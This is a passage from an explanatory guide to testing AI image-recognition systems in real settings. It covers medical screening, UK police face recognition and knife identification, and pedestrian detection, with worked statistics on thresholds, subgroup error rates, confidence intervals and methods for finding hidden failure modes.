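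The system had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests, but in the clinics it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Slow internet connections also caused delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours. The rejection rate may also vary a lot. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% of images for a Thai screening study.

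Rejecting a bad image is often correct, but the evaluator has to decide how to count rejections. Suppose 1,000 people attend screening and 100 have the disease. The system rejects the images of 200 people, 20 of whom have the disease. Among the other 800, it detects 76 of the 80 cases and wrongly flags 72 of the 720 healthy people.

| Treatment of the 200 rejections | Sensitivity | Healthy people sent on for a further check |
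|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 95% | 10% |
| Count them as referrals, and everyone attends | 96% | 28% |
| Count them as referrals, and nobody attends | 76% | 28% |

A vendor could honestly publish the top row. The clinic's results will fall between the other two rows, depending on how many patients can take another day off work. The example assumes that disease is as common among the rejected patients as among the rest. It may be more common, since older people are more likely to have cataracts, which make the retina harder to photograph.

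*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. It also reports that 31.5% of patients needed a referral, whether for eye disease, poor vision or unreadable images. The health service needs both figures because its specialists have to see everyone referred.

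Taking cases in sequence keeps borderline cases in the test. Staff who choose the cases themselves tend to pick ones with a clear answer. But sequential samples have to be large when the condition is rare. At 6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, a hospital needs about 16,700 examinations to collect 100 cancers. If the system finds 90 of them, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. A hospital that can't wait for that many examinations can add older confirmed cancers to measure sensitivity, but it should take the false alarm rate and positive predictive value from the sequential cases only.

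### Recent tests in medical imaging

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) followed most of this procedure. It tested eight commercial systems on every screening visit with images at one National Health Service (NHS) programme in London in 2021 and 2022, a total of 202,886 visits and about 1.2 million images. None of the images had been used to train any of the systems. The companies supplied their software but never saw the human graders' answers. If a system could not assess an image, the researchers counted that as a positive result, because a person would have to look at it.

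The systems detected between 83.7% and 98.7% of the cases that needed referral, and between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of the most advanced form of the disease. Most met the programme's standard for human graders, who are expected to find more than 85% of referable cases. The systems differed far more in their false alarms, flagging between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no retinopathy for a human grader to check. All eight had European certification as medical devices or were awaiting it, so the NHS could not have used certification to identify which ones would save any work.

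Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 companies, and the 17 that did not take part may have had weaker products. The result also applies most directly to clinics that work like this one. Its staff use eye drops to widen the pupils before taking the photographs, and a clinic that skips the drops would probably get more unreadable images.

Breast screening shows why testing on old images may not be enough. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), two Google managers summarise tests of the company's system on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. The system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first of the two radiologists who normally read each case, without a loss of specificity. Google then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites in London, without letting it affect anyone's care. This trial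 revealed a distribution shift between the older training data and current mammograms, and the researchers adjusted the system's thresholds while monitoring how many women it would recall.

A silent trial of this kind is a low-risk safeguard, because the hospital can discover the problem before any patient is affected. Google had also set a separate threshold for each of the five services in the earlier test. That is sensible if a hospital will do the same in practice, but the cases used to set the threshold must not also be used to measure performance.

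Shift can occur within a single hospital too. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on images from the first year of the pandemic, but 0.67 on a set from the same institution that covered a period almost a year longer. The disease, the patients and the treatments had all changed over that time. Chance differences in how the data are divided can also produce such a gap, so the researchers re-divided the original training set 200 times.

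Some medical imaging systems in these recent studies performed very well on new patients, and none of the studies suggests that such systems generally fail outside the laboratory. But performance varied too much between products, and between periods at one hospital, for a buyer to assume that a given system will perform well.

### Faces as police cameras record them

Face recognition benchmarks have reported accuracies as high as 99.95%. The best-known are run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and London's Metropolitan Police is among the forces that cite them. Canmetin and colleagues, who work at the Oxford Internet Institute, object to using these results to predict how well a system will work on the street, for three reasons:

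- Image quality: benchmark photographs are mostly clear and still, while street cameras record faces at an angle, in motion, in bad weather, or behind masks and sunglasses.
- Database size: NIST searches up to 12 million faces, but some services search hundreds of millions.
- Demographics: the people in the test may not resemble the people the police will scan. A British laboratory test that the Metropolitan Police relies on included few people aged 12 to 18 and no younger children.

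The objection about size matters less for British police than for a company that searches the whole internet. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) reports that the UK's Police National Database has about 16 million searchable images, not far from NIST's 12 million faces. Watchlists for live facial recognition are much smaller.

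The objection about image quality is harder to answer. NIST has added more difficult images, and 14% of its dataset now comes from webcams at service desks. This makes its rankings more relevant to imperfect images, but someone at a service desk stands still and close to the camera. Canmetin and colleagues argue that such images are still simpler than those in real deployments. A police force can't tell from results on these images how a system will handle a blurred still from a shop's security camera.

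Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023), in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, designed a test closer to a police investigation. The software received one photograph taken in uncontrolled conditions and had to pick the same person from six standard mugshot-style images, so a random guess would be right 16.7% of the time. The other five images showed the most similar faces in the dataset. Two widely used networks, FaceNet and ArcFace, had scored 95% to 99% on other tests. On real faces in this test, FaceNet was right 73.1% of the time and ArcFace 82.7%.

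Researchers tested the face recognition models FaceNet and ArcFace on 200,000 computer-generated faces, varying one condition at a time. When the person wore dark glasses or a mask, turned their head and stood in low light, accuracy fell to 63.1% for FaceNet and 88.4% for ArcFace.

Much of the drop from 95% came from the lookalikes, not from poor images. With less similar faces in the line-up, FaceNet's accuracy on the generated faces rose from 75.5% to 94.9%. Low light alone had almost no effect on either network. The line-up always included the right person, so the test didn't measure how often the software would pick an innocent person when the suspect is absent, which may be the more dangerous error. Both networks are also old. The study is therefore stronger evidence that test design matters than of how police software performs today.

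Real searches are harder to interpret. Police Scotland ran 3,813 facial searches of the national database in 2023–24, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found evidence of only 57 matches, or 1.5%. The review raises concerns about image quality. The faulty images were in the database, where a software problem and heavy compression had left many custody photographs taken between 2019 and 2024 too poor to search, so even a perfect picture of a suspect would not match them.

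The review did not measure how many matches the police lost this way. The 1.5% figure is also not the true positive identification rate, because nobody knows how many of the people sought were in the database. If 100 of them were, the system found 57%, but if 1,000 were, it found under 6%. Police Scotland kept no figures on wrong or missed matches. It could estimate the rate by searching the database with security camera images of people it has already identified by other means and whose custody photographs are on file.

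Ho, Black and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Shift and Emerging Questions in Facial Recognition Technology*, recommend that buyers test a product on their own images before they sign a contract. The buyer labels some of these images, keeps them from the vendor, and decides in advance what the product must achieve on them. It then repeats the test periodically and whenever the vendor makes an important change to the model.

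### Varying the conditions on purpose

A sample of ordinary cases may contain very few of the conditions in which a system struggles, so an evaluator also has to seek them out. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) did this for a system that identifies knives for British police. An officer uploads a photograph of a seized knife, and the system ranks similar knives from a catalogue of 543 types. The researchers made one set of 443 moderately difficult photographs and another of 150 hard ones, many from real investigations, with odd angles, clutter or a partly hidden blade. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is higher when the correct images are nearer the top.

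| Database | Moderate photographs | Hard photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue only | 86.5% | 65.3% |
| Catalogue plus about 125,000 other images | 85.7% | 63.4% |

Harder photographs lowered the system's score by about 21 points, while the larger database lowered it by two points at most. Database size may still matter for faces, because some of the images added here were everyday photographs rather than knives and were easy to rule out. An evaluator should enlarge the database with plausible wrong answers, as Norman and colleagues did with their lookalikes.

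Police forces across the UK have already used the knife system, but Mustafa and Husain note that nobody has measured its accuracy in the field. Records of its use don't show how often its first suggestion is right.

The same study tested experimental software that describes what happens in video from officers' body-worn cameras. On 27 public recordings, 13.6% of the events that the best version reported had no support in the footage. Its score for detecting events, which combines precision and recall, was 63.1% overall but 49.7% on recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise. There were only three such recordings, so the 49.7% figure is rough. Still, confrontations are often noisy, and an invented event could do the most harm in a recording of one.

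Evaluators should test conditions together as well as separately. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, glasses and masks lowered ArcFace's score by 4.2 points, turned heads lowered it by 1.8, and low light had no effect. All three together lowered it by 7.2 points, somewhat more than the sum of the separate drops. A system that passes each test separately could still fail on a masked person whose head is turned.

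AAA, the American motoring organisation, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, have driven cars with automatic braking towards pedestrian dummies in the dark. AAA found that systems that often worked by day were ineffective at night. IIHS found that reflective clothing, which helps human drivers see people, could stop some cars from recognising a dummy as a pedestrian. Road workers wear such clothing for protection, so a test that used only dummies in ordinary clothes would leave out people who are often close to traffic.

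A track test of these conditions soon requires many runs. Three kinds of clothing, three levels of light and two speeds make 18 combinations, and ten runs of each make 180 runs. Ten runs of one combination without a collision are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. Testers can use simulation to find the worst combinations and then spend most of their track time on those. They also need to repeat some runs in rain and with a dirty camera, because a dry track and a clean windscreen are favourable conditions.

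### External in name only

Vendors may describe a test as external when it is only partly so. Some of the most useful checks concern how the testers handled the data:

- Did any patient appear in both the training and the test images? Zech and colleagues kept all of a patient's X-rays from NIH or Mount Sinai in the same group. If they had divided the images at random, the networks could have met the same chests again in the test.
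- Did anyone use the test answers to set the threshold? Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test set so that sensitivity would be 95%. That is fine for comparing models, but a hospital can't do it for future patients, because it doesn't yet know who has pneumonia.
- Who chose the cases, and how many did they leave out? The vendor should be able to account for every case between the first and last dates of the test.
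- Was it the version now on sale, with the same threshold? A result for last year's model may not apply to this year's.

A test can pass all of these checks and still be external only to the developer. If a company builds a system in California and it passes an external test in Texas, a hospital in Glasgow with different scanners still has to run its own test.

Developers of large models trained on internet data may not know exactly which images were in the training data. Mustafa and Husain warn that the models in their video test may have been trained on the same public recordings, or on news reports about them. Evaluators of such models should use private images, or images taken after the model's training ended, and keep them off the internet so that they can reuse them.

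## Measuring performance for different groups of people

Even a test on realistic images can mislead if it produces only one average for everyone. Evaluators also need separate error rates for subgroups, which are sets of people who share a recorded characteristic, such as age, or a combination of characteristics. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers on 1,270 photographs of African and European parliamentarians. No system misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Reporting results only by gender or only by skin color would have understated the problem, because darker-skinned women would have been averaged with people the systems classified more accurately.

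Evaluators still use the method, although those products are long out of date and guessing gender is a different task from identifying a person. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) applies it to the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, published enough detail for outsiders to check its conclusions.

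### Testing the police database software

The software performs retrospective facial recognition. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns the most similar custody photographs. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and a database of about 180,000 real custody images. It measured the true positive identification rate with 3,513 searches in which the database contained a photograph of the volunteer, and the false positive identification rate with 3,914 searches in which it did not.

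With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold always returns somebody, even if the person sought is not in the database. The table shows the results when the laboratory applied thresholds.

| Group (volunteers) | False positives at 0.7 | False positives at 0.8 | Correct identifications at 0.8 | Correct identifications at 0.9 |
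|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (401) | 32.6% | 2.7% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| Asian women (53) | 48.0% | 3.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men (45) | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women (60) | 71.6% | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men (51) | 26.8% | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women (82) | 14.9% | 0.1% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men (86) | 8.4% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the overall false positive rate was 2.7%, but it was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate for Black volunteers combines very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%).

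Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive, but the software then identified only 83.0% of Black men correctly, compared with 99.0% of Asian men. The disparity had been in false positives for Black women and was now in missed identifications of Black men. A threshold of 0.85 was a compromise, with a false positive rate of 1.2% for Black women and 95.3% of Black men identified correctly.

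A false positive in this kind of search can make someone in the database a suspect. It does not directly affect the person in the submitted picture. The person wrongly matched usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so false positives on pictures of Black women mostly expose other Black women to suspicion.

The percentages do not predict police error rates. The volunteers' pictures were in focus and mostly well posed, unlike many stills from security cameras. The real database also holds about 100 times as many images, so the false positive rate at a given threshold is probably higher there.

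### Which threshold the police used

The police threshold is not public, but it was probably about 0.8 or lower. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a true match rate of "over 99%" at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, the rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and higher at lower thresholds, but only 97.4% at 0.85. If the police threshold was much lower than 0.8, the false positive rates in the first column of the table are a better guide than those in the second.

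Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Amanda Blakeman, the council's lead for the database, confirmed the "decision to revert to the original algorithm threshold" in a statement that DESIblitz published. The laboratory had shared initial findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to a written answer by the minister Jones (2026), in *Police*.

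The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In the laboratory's test, raising the setting from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct identifications by only about seven percentage points. Most of the lost leads may have been false matches. Or real pictures may have scored lower than the volunteers' pictures did, so that the stricter setting also discarded many true matches. The police would have had to check a sample of the lost leads to find out.

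The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but later figures suggest that it was not the stricter one. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's summary of a police inspectorate report, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), the inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

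### How much 401 people can show

The 3,914 searches without a true match sound like a large sample, but they used about ten pictures of each volunteer. If a woman closely resembles someone in the database, many of her pictures may produce a false match. Statisticians call such data clustered. If the searches had been independent, the standard error of the overall false positive rate (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) would have been

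√(0.027 × 0.973 / 3,914) ≈ 0.26 percentage points

The laboratory's figure is 0.5 points, about what 1,000 independent searches would give. An evaluator who ignored the clustering would publish confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be. Calculating an error rate for each person, then treating people rather than pictures as the sample, corrects this.

A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly two standard errors below the estimate to two above it. For Black women at a threshold of 0.8, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the true false positive rate could be from about 5% to 15%. Even the low end of this wide range is far above the estimate for White volunteers.

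Ratios between groups can be much less certain. Wilding and Boffey report that, at some settings, the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women, which matches the 9.9% and 0.1% in the table. The gap between the groups is real, but "100 times" is a poor estimate of its size because it depends on one volunteer. The estimate for all White volunteers is 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04%, as happens when one person accounts for all of a group's errors. That person was a woman, because White men had no false positives. If she had not volunteered, the ratio would have been infinite, and with a second woman like her it would have been about 50.

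Results for groups with no errors need similar caution. When no errors occur among *n* people, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. None of the 60 Black women triggered a false positive at a threshold of 0.9, but up to 5% of Black women still could. Taking several pictures of each woman helps less than recruiting more women. To bring the limit down to 1%, the laboratory would have needed about 300 people in each group, or 1,800 for the six groups in the table. The calculation also assumes that the volunteers are a random sample of their group, which actors and cadets are not.

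Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller. Two genders, three ethnic groups and four age bands make 24 combinations, averaging about 16 volunteers each. Even if the software made no errors on 16 people, its true error rate for that group could be almost 19%. The laboratory reported age separately from ethnicity, so its results don't show how well the software works for young Black women, although both young people and Black women had high false positive rates. It gave no separate results for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity. An evaluator who suspects a problem with a particular combination should recruit extra people from that group before the test, rather than search for patterns in tiny groups afterwards.

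Searching for gaps between groups is risky because every extra comparison is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. The laboratory made twelve main comparisons, six for each type of error, and called a gap statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the probability of finding at least one significant gap would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

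The laboratory judged that it did not need to correct for multiple comparisons. A simple correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.4%. The differences by ethnicity and the false positive gap between Black women and Black men easily pass this stricter test, but the overall false positive gap between women and men (3.8% against 1.5%) does not. That overall gap came mainly from false positives among Black women. Asian women had a lower false positive rate than Asian men, and the rates for White women and men were almost the same.

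### Three definitions of "equitable"

The laboratory gives three criteria for calling a system equitable. The wording in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), its report on the planned replacement for the Cognitec software, makes clear that meeting any one of them is enough:

- Performance does not vary between demographic groups.
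- Performance varies, but the variation is not statistically significant.
- Performance varies, but the variation is inconsequential for the people affected.

The significance criterion is the weakest, because a system is more likely to pass if the test is smaller. With a sample of ten people, almost any system would count as "equitable". The problem also arises in tests of realistic size. In the Idemia test, at a threshold of 2010 on the company's own scoring scale, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference across combinations of ethnicity and gender at that threshold, but this doesn't show that a gap of almost six percentage points is unreal or harmless.

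A better approach is to decide on the largest acceptable gap before the test and then require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within it. In the Cognitec test at a threshold of 0.9, the software identified 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051), but its 95% confidence interval ran from about zero to 14 percentage points. If the police had set a limit of five points, the test would not have shown whether the true gap was within it.

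A system can meet the criterion of no variation between groups by failing equally often for everyone, as it would if it never returned a match. Test results also cover only the people tested, so small groups with identical results can still have different true error rates.

Idemia's software met this criterion. Every true match scored at least 3981, and no false match scored above 3051, so any threshold between these scores gave no errors in any group. This is much better than Cognitec's result on the same volunteers. But the test used clear pictures and a database of about 180,000 images. Blurred pictures would lower the scores of true matches, and a larger database would contain closer lookalikes, so the range of safe thresholds could shrink or disappear. The Home Office therefore needs to repeat the test on the real database with pictures from real investigations.

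The most relevant question is whether a difference is inconsequential, but answering it requires a judgement about harm. The laboratory sets no numerical limit. It reasons that a missed match has little effect on the person in the submitted picture and none on people in the database. That is reasonable if the only concern is who falls under suspicion, but it leaves out the victims of suspects the software fails to identify. Those victims also have an interest in equal performance.

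Competent teams can disagree about whether a difference between groups is statistically significant. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes two studies of the force's live facial recognition software. Researchers at Cambridge University and at the National Physical Laboratory both found that it identified Black men more reliably than any other group, but only the Cambridge team found the difference statistically significant. Neither study found that the software wrongly flagged any group disproportionately.

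Essex Police paused its deployments after the Cambridge study, then chose a threshold of 55 after receiving the laboratory's study. The force lists 55, 60 and 65 as settings at which the laboratory found no significant bias, while Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* lists 55 and 63. Computer Weekly reports that the laboratory had earlier called NEC's NeoFace software equitable across gender and ethnicity at a threshold of 0.6. Each finding applies to one product at particular settings, so a claim that the software is fair is incomplete without a threshold. Thresholds from different products are not on the same scale.

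### Who gets searched

Even software with equal error rates will produce more false matches for a group that the police search more often. The laboratory examined this by reweighting its results at a threshold of 0.7. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the false top matches and White men 4%. When the searches followed the mix of people arrested in England and Wales, Black women made up 9% and White men 29%. The laboratory concluded that who gets searched can have a larger effect than bias in the algorithm.

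That is true of those two groups, but the same figures also show how much the algorithm contributes:

| Group | Share of population | Share of searches, if they follow arrests | Share of false top matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9.3% | 7.9% | 31% |
| Black | 4.0% | 9.6% | 25% |
| White | 81.7% | 82.5% | 43% |

The choice of searches raises the Black share from 4.0% to 9.6%, and the software then raises it to 25%, a slightly larger proportional increase. For Asian people, the choice of searches explains none of the excess, because they make up a smaller share of searches than of the population. The laboratory's conclusion is therefore not a reason to ignore the algorithm.

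The make-up of the database also matters, because false matches usually come from the same group as the person sought. The laboratory's database had about 30,000 images from each of the six groups. If the real database of 19 million images followed the arrest figures, it would contain about 190,000 images of Black women and 13 million of White men. White men would then have far more potential lookalikes than in the test, which could considerably narrow the gap between groups. A balanced database is fair for comparing how well the software handles different faces, but predicting who will fall under suspicion requires a database with the same mix of groups as the real one.

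Police forces can measure whom officers scan without testing any software. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone with a phone and search for the face on the spot. People from ethnic minorities were 24% of those officers chose to scan in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), citing figures reported by the Guardian. People from ethnic minorities are about 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested. They were therefore about four times as likely as White people to be scanned, and would be about four times as likely to be wrongly matched even if the software had the same error rate for everyone.

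### Patients

In medicine, the more dangerous disparity is often in the rate of missed disease. For a 2021 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained neural networks on large public collections of chest X-rays and measured how often the networks labelled a sick patient as having no finding, an error they called underdiagnosis. The rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

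Underdiagnosis is a useful measure because it corresponds to a harm. If a hospital used a network to decide which X-rays a doctor should read first, the patients it underdiagnosed could wait longest. An AUC for each group would not show this directly.

Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker argued in 2022 that the cause of the gap was harder to establish. The collections' labels come largely from software that reads doctors' reports, and they may be less accurate for some groups. The groups also differ in which diseases they have and how often. A network could therefore have different error rates in two groups even if it handled their images the same way. A doctor deciding whether to trust the network still needs to know about the gap, but a developer who wants to fix it has to find the cause, which may mean asking several radiologists to relabel a sample of X-rays from each group.

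Neural networks can tell a patient's recorded race from an X-ray, which doctors can't do. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that networks can use demographic information as a shortcut, for example by treating age or race as a clue to disease instead of relying on signs in the lungs. Methods that discouraged such shortcuts reduced the performance gaps between groups on new images from the original source, often with little loss of accuracy, but a method that works in one hospital may not work in another.

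But the fairest networks at the original hospital were often not the fairest on images from elsewhere. A shortcut depends on the correlation between disease and demographics in one set of patients, and that correlation changes from place to place. Networks that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in new settings. A hospital therefore can't rely on a vendor's accuracy or fairness results, and has to break down the results of its own local test by subgroup.

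Newer models trained on X-rays together with their written reports still have this problem. In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Yang and colleagues tested such models, including CheXzero, which matches specialists on some diagnoses. The models underdiagnosed marginalised groups more than radiologists did, and the gaps were larger for people in more than one of these groups, such as Black women. Comparing the models with radiologists is useful because some patients are harder to diagnose whoever reads the scan. If both the software and the doctors do worse on a group, the images or labels may be partly responsible, but if only the software does worse, using it could create a new inequality.

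### Pedestrians

Studies of pedestrian detection have found performance gaps by age and skin tone, with stronger evidence for age. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern tested standard detectors on American street scenes and found them less accurate on people with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor people being partly hidden explained the gap. The detectors were research models that several newer generations have since replaced.

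Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight newer detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The clearest gap was between children and adults, with the detectors missing children considerably more often. Gaps between men and women appeared at night. The researchers labelled the age of about 20,000 pedestrians but the skin tone of only about 3,500, so their evidence on skin tone is thinner. Skin tone can be hard to see because a pedestrian in a street scene may be only a few dozen pixels tall, with a covered or shaded face, and the people whose skin tone is visible are probably also the easiest to detect.

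If a detector misses children more often than adults, the cause may be their size in the image. Children are shorter, so they occupy fewer pixels at the same distance, and small objects are generally harder to detect. An evaluator can test this explanation by comparing children and adults who appear the same height in the image. If the gap disappears, a higher-resolution camera may solve the problem. The evaluator should still report the gap at equal distances, because a car's stopping distance doesn't depend on the height of the person ahead.

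None of these studies shows that cars hit more children or more people with dark skin because of their detectors. A car may also use radar, and it has many frames in which to detect someone. A track test would give more direct evidence if child and adult dummies moved in the same way and were tested at the same speeds, distances and light levels. If the child dummy runs out from behind a parked car while the adult dummy crosses an open road, the test can't separate the effect of size from the effect of appearing suddenly.

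### Finding suitable test images

Researchers built many older face datasets by taking photographs from the internet without consent and having strangers guess each person's demographic group. In November 2025, Sony AI released an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants gave consent, received payment and can withdraw their images. They described their own characteristics, such as age and ancestry, and the dataset records details of the lighting, camera and setting.

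These details let a developer investigate why a system does worse on some people. If the system fails on faces in shadow, the developer can compare people of different ancestry in similar light. FHIBE is less useful for showing that no gap exists. It averages about 24 people per country, and a system that makes no errors on 24 people could still have an error rate of about 12%. A developer can use FHIBE to find problems early, but it contains no medical scans or police footage, so a hospital or police force still needs test images from its own setting.

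### Comparing gaps and closing them

A gap can look large or small depending on whether the evaluator divides one rate by the other or subtracts them. The two methods can even disagree about whether a gap is growing. In the Cognitec test, lowering the threshold shrank the ratio between Black and White women's false positive rates but widened the difference:

| Threshold | Black women | White women | Ratio | Difference |
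|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.9% | 0.1% | about 100 | 9.8 points |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 12 | 35.3 points |
| 0.7 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 5 | 56.7 points |

A police force that reported only the ratio could lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 and claim to have made its system twenty times fairer, even though the change would make the system much worse for both groups.

A ratio can also exaggerate a small risk. CaraComp repeats a finding that a leading algorithm's false positive rate was 358 times as high among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800; if it were 0.1%, the women's would be about 36%. The ratio shows that the algorithm performs very differently for the two groups, but readers need the actual rates to know how many people the false positives affect.

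Closing a performance gap between groups is not always an improvement. Suppose a system detects 90% of cancers in one group of women and 80% in another. The hospital could equalise the rates by raising the threshold for the first group until the system found only 80% of their cancers. For every 100 women with cancer in that group, ten more would go undetected, and no one in the other group would be better off. Philosophers call this levelling down. In 2022, Haoran Zhang and colleagues found it in practice when they compared methods for making chest X-ray classifiers fairer. The methods that equalised performance between groups did so by making it worse for every group.

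Raising the police threshold reduces false positives for every group and narrows the gaps between groups, but the system also misses more suspects. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the police and the public weigh a false lead against a missed suspect, and on how many false leads officers catch before acting on them.

Better software can sometimes reduce the gap without this sacrifice. The products can be compared fairly at similar overall false positive rates. At 2.7% overall, Cognitec's rates ranged from 0.0% for White men to 9.9% for Black women. At 2.0% overall, Idemia's ranged from 0.8% for Black men to 3.8% for Black women, and it still made every correct identification. White men had a higher rate with Idemia, 1.9% compared with 0.0%, which a buyer who looked only at the gap would miss. Idemia also had settings that produced no errors for any group in the test, so no group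 did worse at those settings.

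## Finding and ranking the ways a system fails

Reporting results separately for men and women or for different ethnic groups reveals only the weaknesses that match a recorded characteristic. A system may also fail on a rare form of a disease or on X-rays from one old machine, and the hospital's database may not label those cases. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the data available to developers. To find such failures, an evaluator has to start from the system's errors.

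The aim is a list of failure modes, each with its cause and its effect. The work has five steps:

1. Collect the errors from a realistic test, along with a sample of correct outputs.
2. Sort the errors into groups that seem to share a cause.
3. Test each suspected cause by changing that factor and nothing else.
4. Rank the failure modes by the harm they could do.
5. Decide which ones the developer must fix before anyone relies on the system.

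Including correct outputs lets reviewers check whether a feature is more common among the errors. If portable machines took 70% of the X-rays that a system got wrong, this suggests they cause errors only if they took a smaller share of the X-rays it got right.

### Good averages over bad subtypes

A medical label usually covers several conditions that look different. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for such unrecognised subtypes. They can affect a system's performance without showing up in its average.

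Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is a worrying example. Doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set already had one. A widely copied network had an AUC of 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, but 0.94 for those with a drain and only 0.77 for those without. The network had apparently learned to use the drain, which is easy to see, as a cue for the disease. But patients with a drain are already being treated, and an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

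Suppose a system misses 5% of collapsed lungs with drains and 40% of those without. Out of 1,000 cases, 800 of them with drains, it finds 760 of the cases with drains and 120 of the 200 without. Its overall sensitivity is 88%, but its sensitivity is 60% for patients without drains, who most need an alert.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding hidden subtypes. In one, a radiologist lists the subtypes in advance and labels the test images accordingly. For a hip fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994, this showed a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures. The method is thorough, but it can't reveal a subtype the radiologist didn't list.

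A radiologist can also look through the errors for a pattern, which is how the chest drain problem was found. This takes less labelling, but a reviewer may miss a pattern that is rare or hard to see.

Finally, software can group similar images and compare the groups' error rates. In the pneumothorax test, 17% of the images in a high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error group, so a doctor comparing the two groups would probably have spotted the difference. On X-rays of bones and joints, the technique did not separate the known subtypes.

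### Letting software group the errors

Several research teams have since built more elaborate tools for this job. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested a well-known one, Domino, on a large collection of known failures. If a bird detector wrongly reported birds in pictures of empty sky, Domino would look for the problem in three steps.

**Embed.** A network trained on pictures and their captions turns each test image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings, so the empty skies are close together. The network can also embed words, which the last step uses.

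**Group.** Domino then looks for groups of images that are alike in three respects: their embedding *z*, their correct label *y* and the detector's output *ŷ*. It does this by adjusting the groups to make the observed data as probable as possible, where the probability for one image is

Σⱼ *P*(group *j*) × *P*(*z* | *j*) × *P*(*y* | *j*)^γ × *P*(*ŷ* | *j*)^γ

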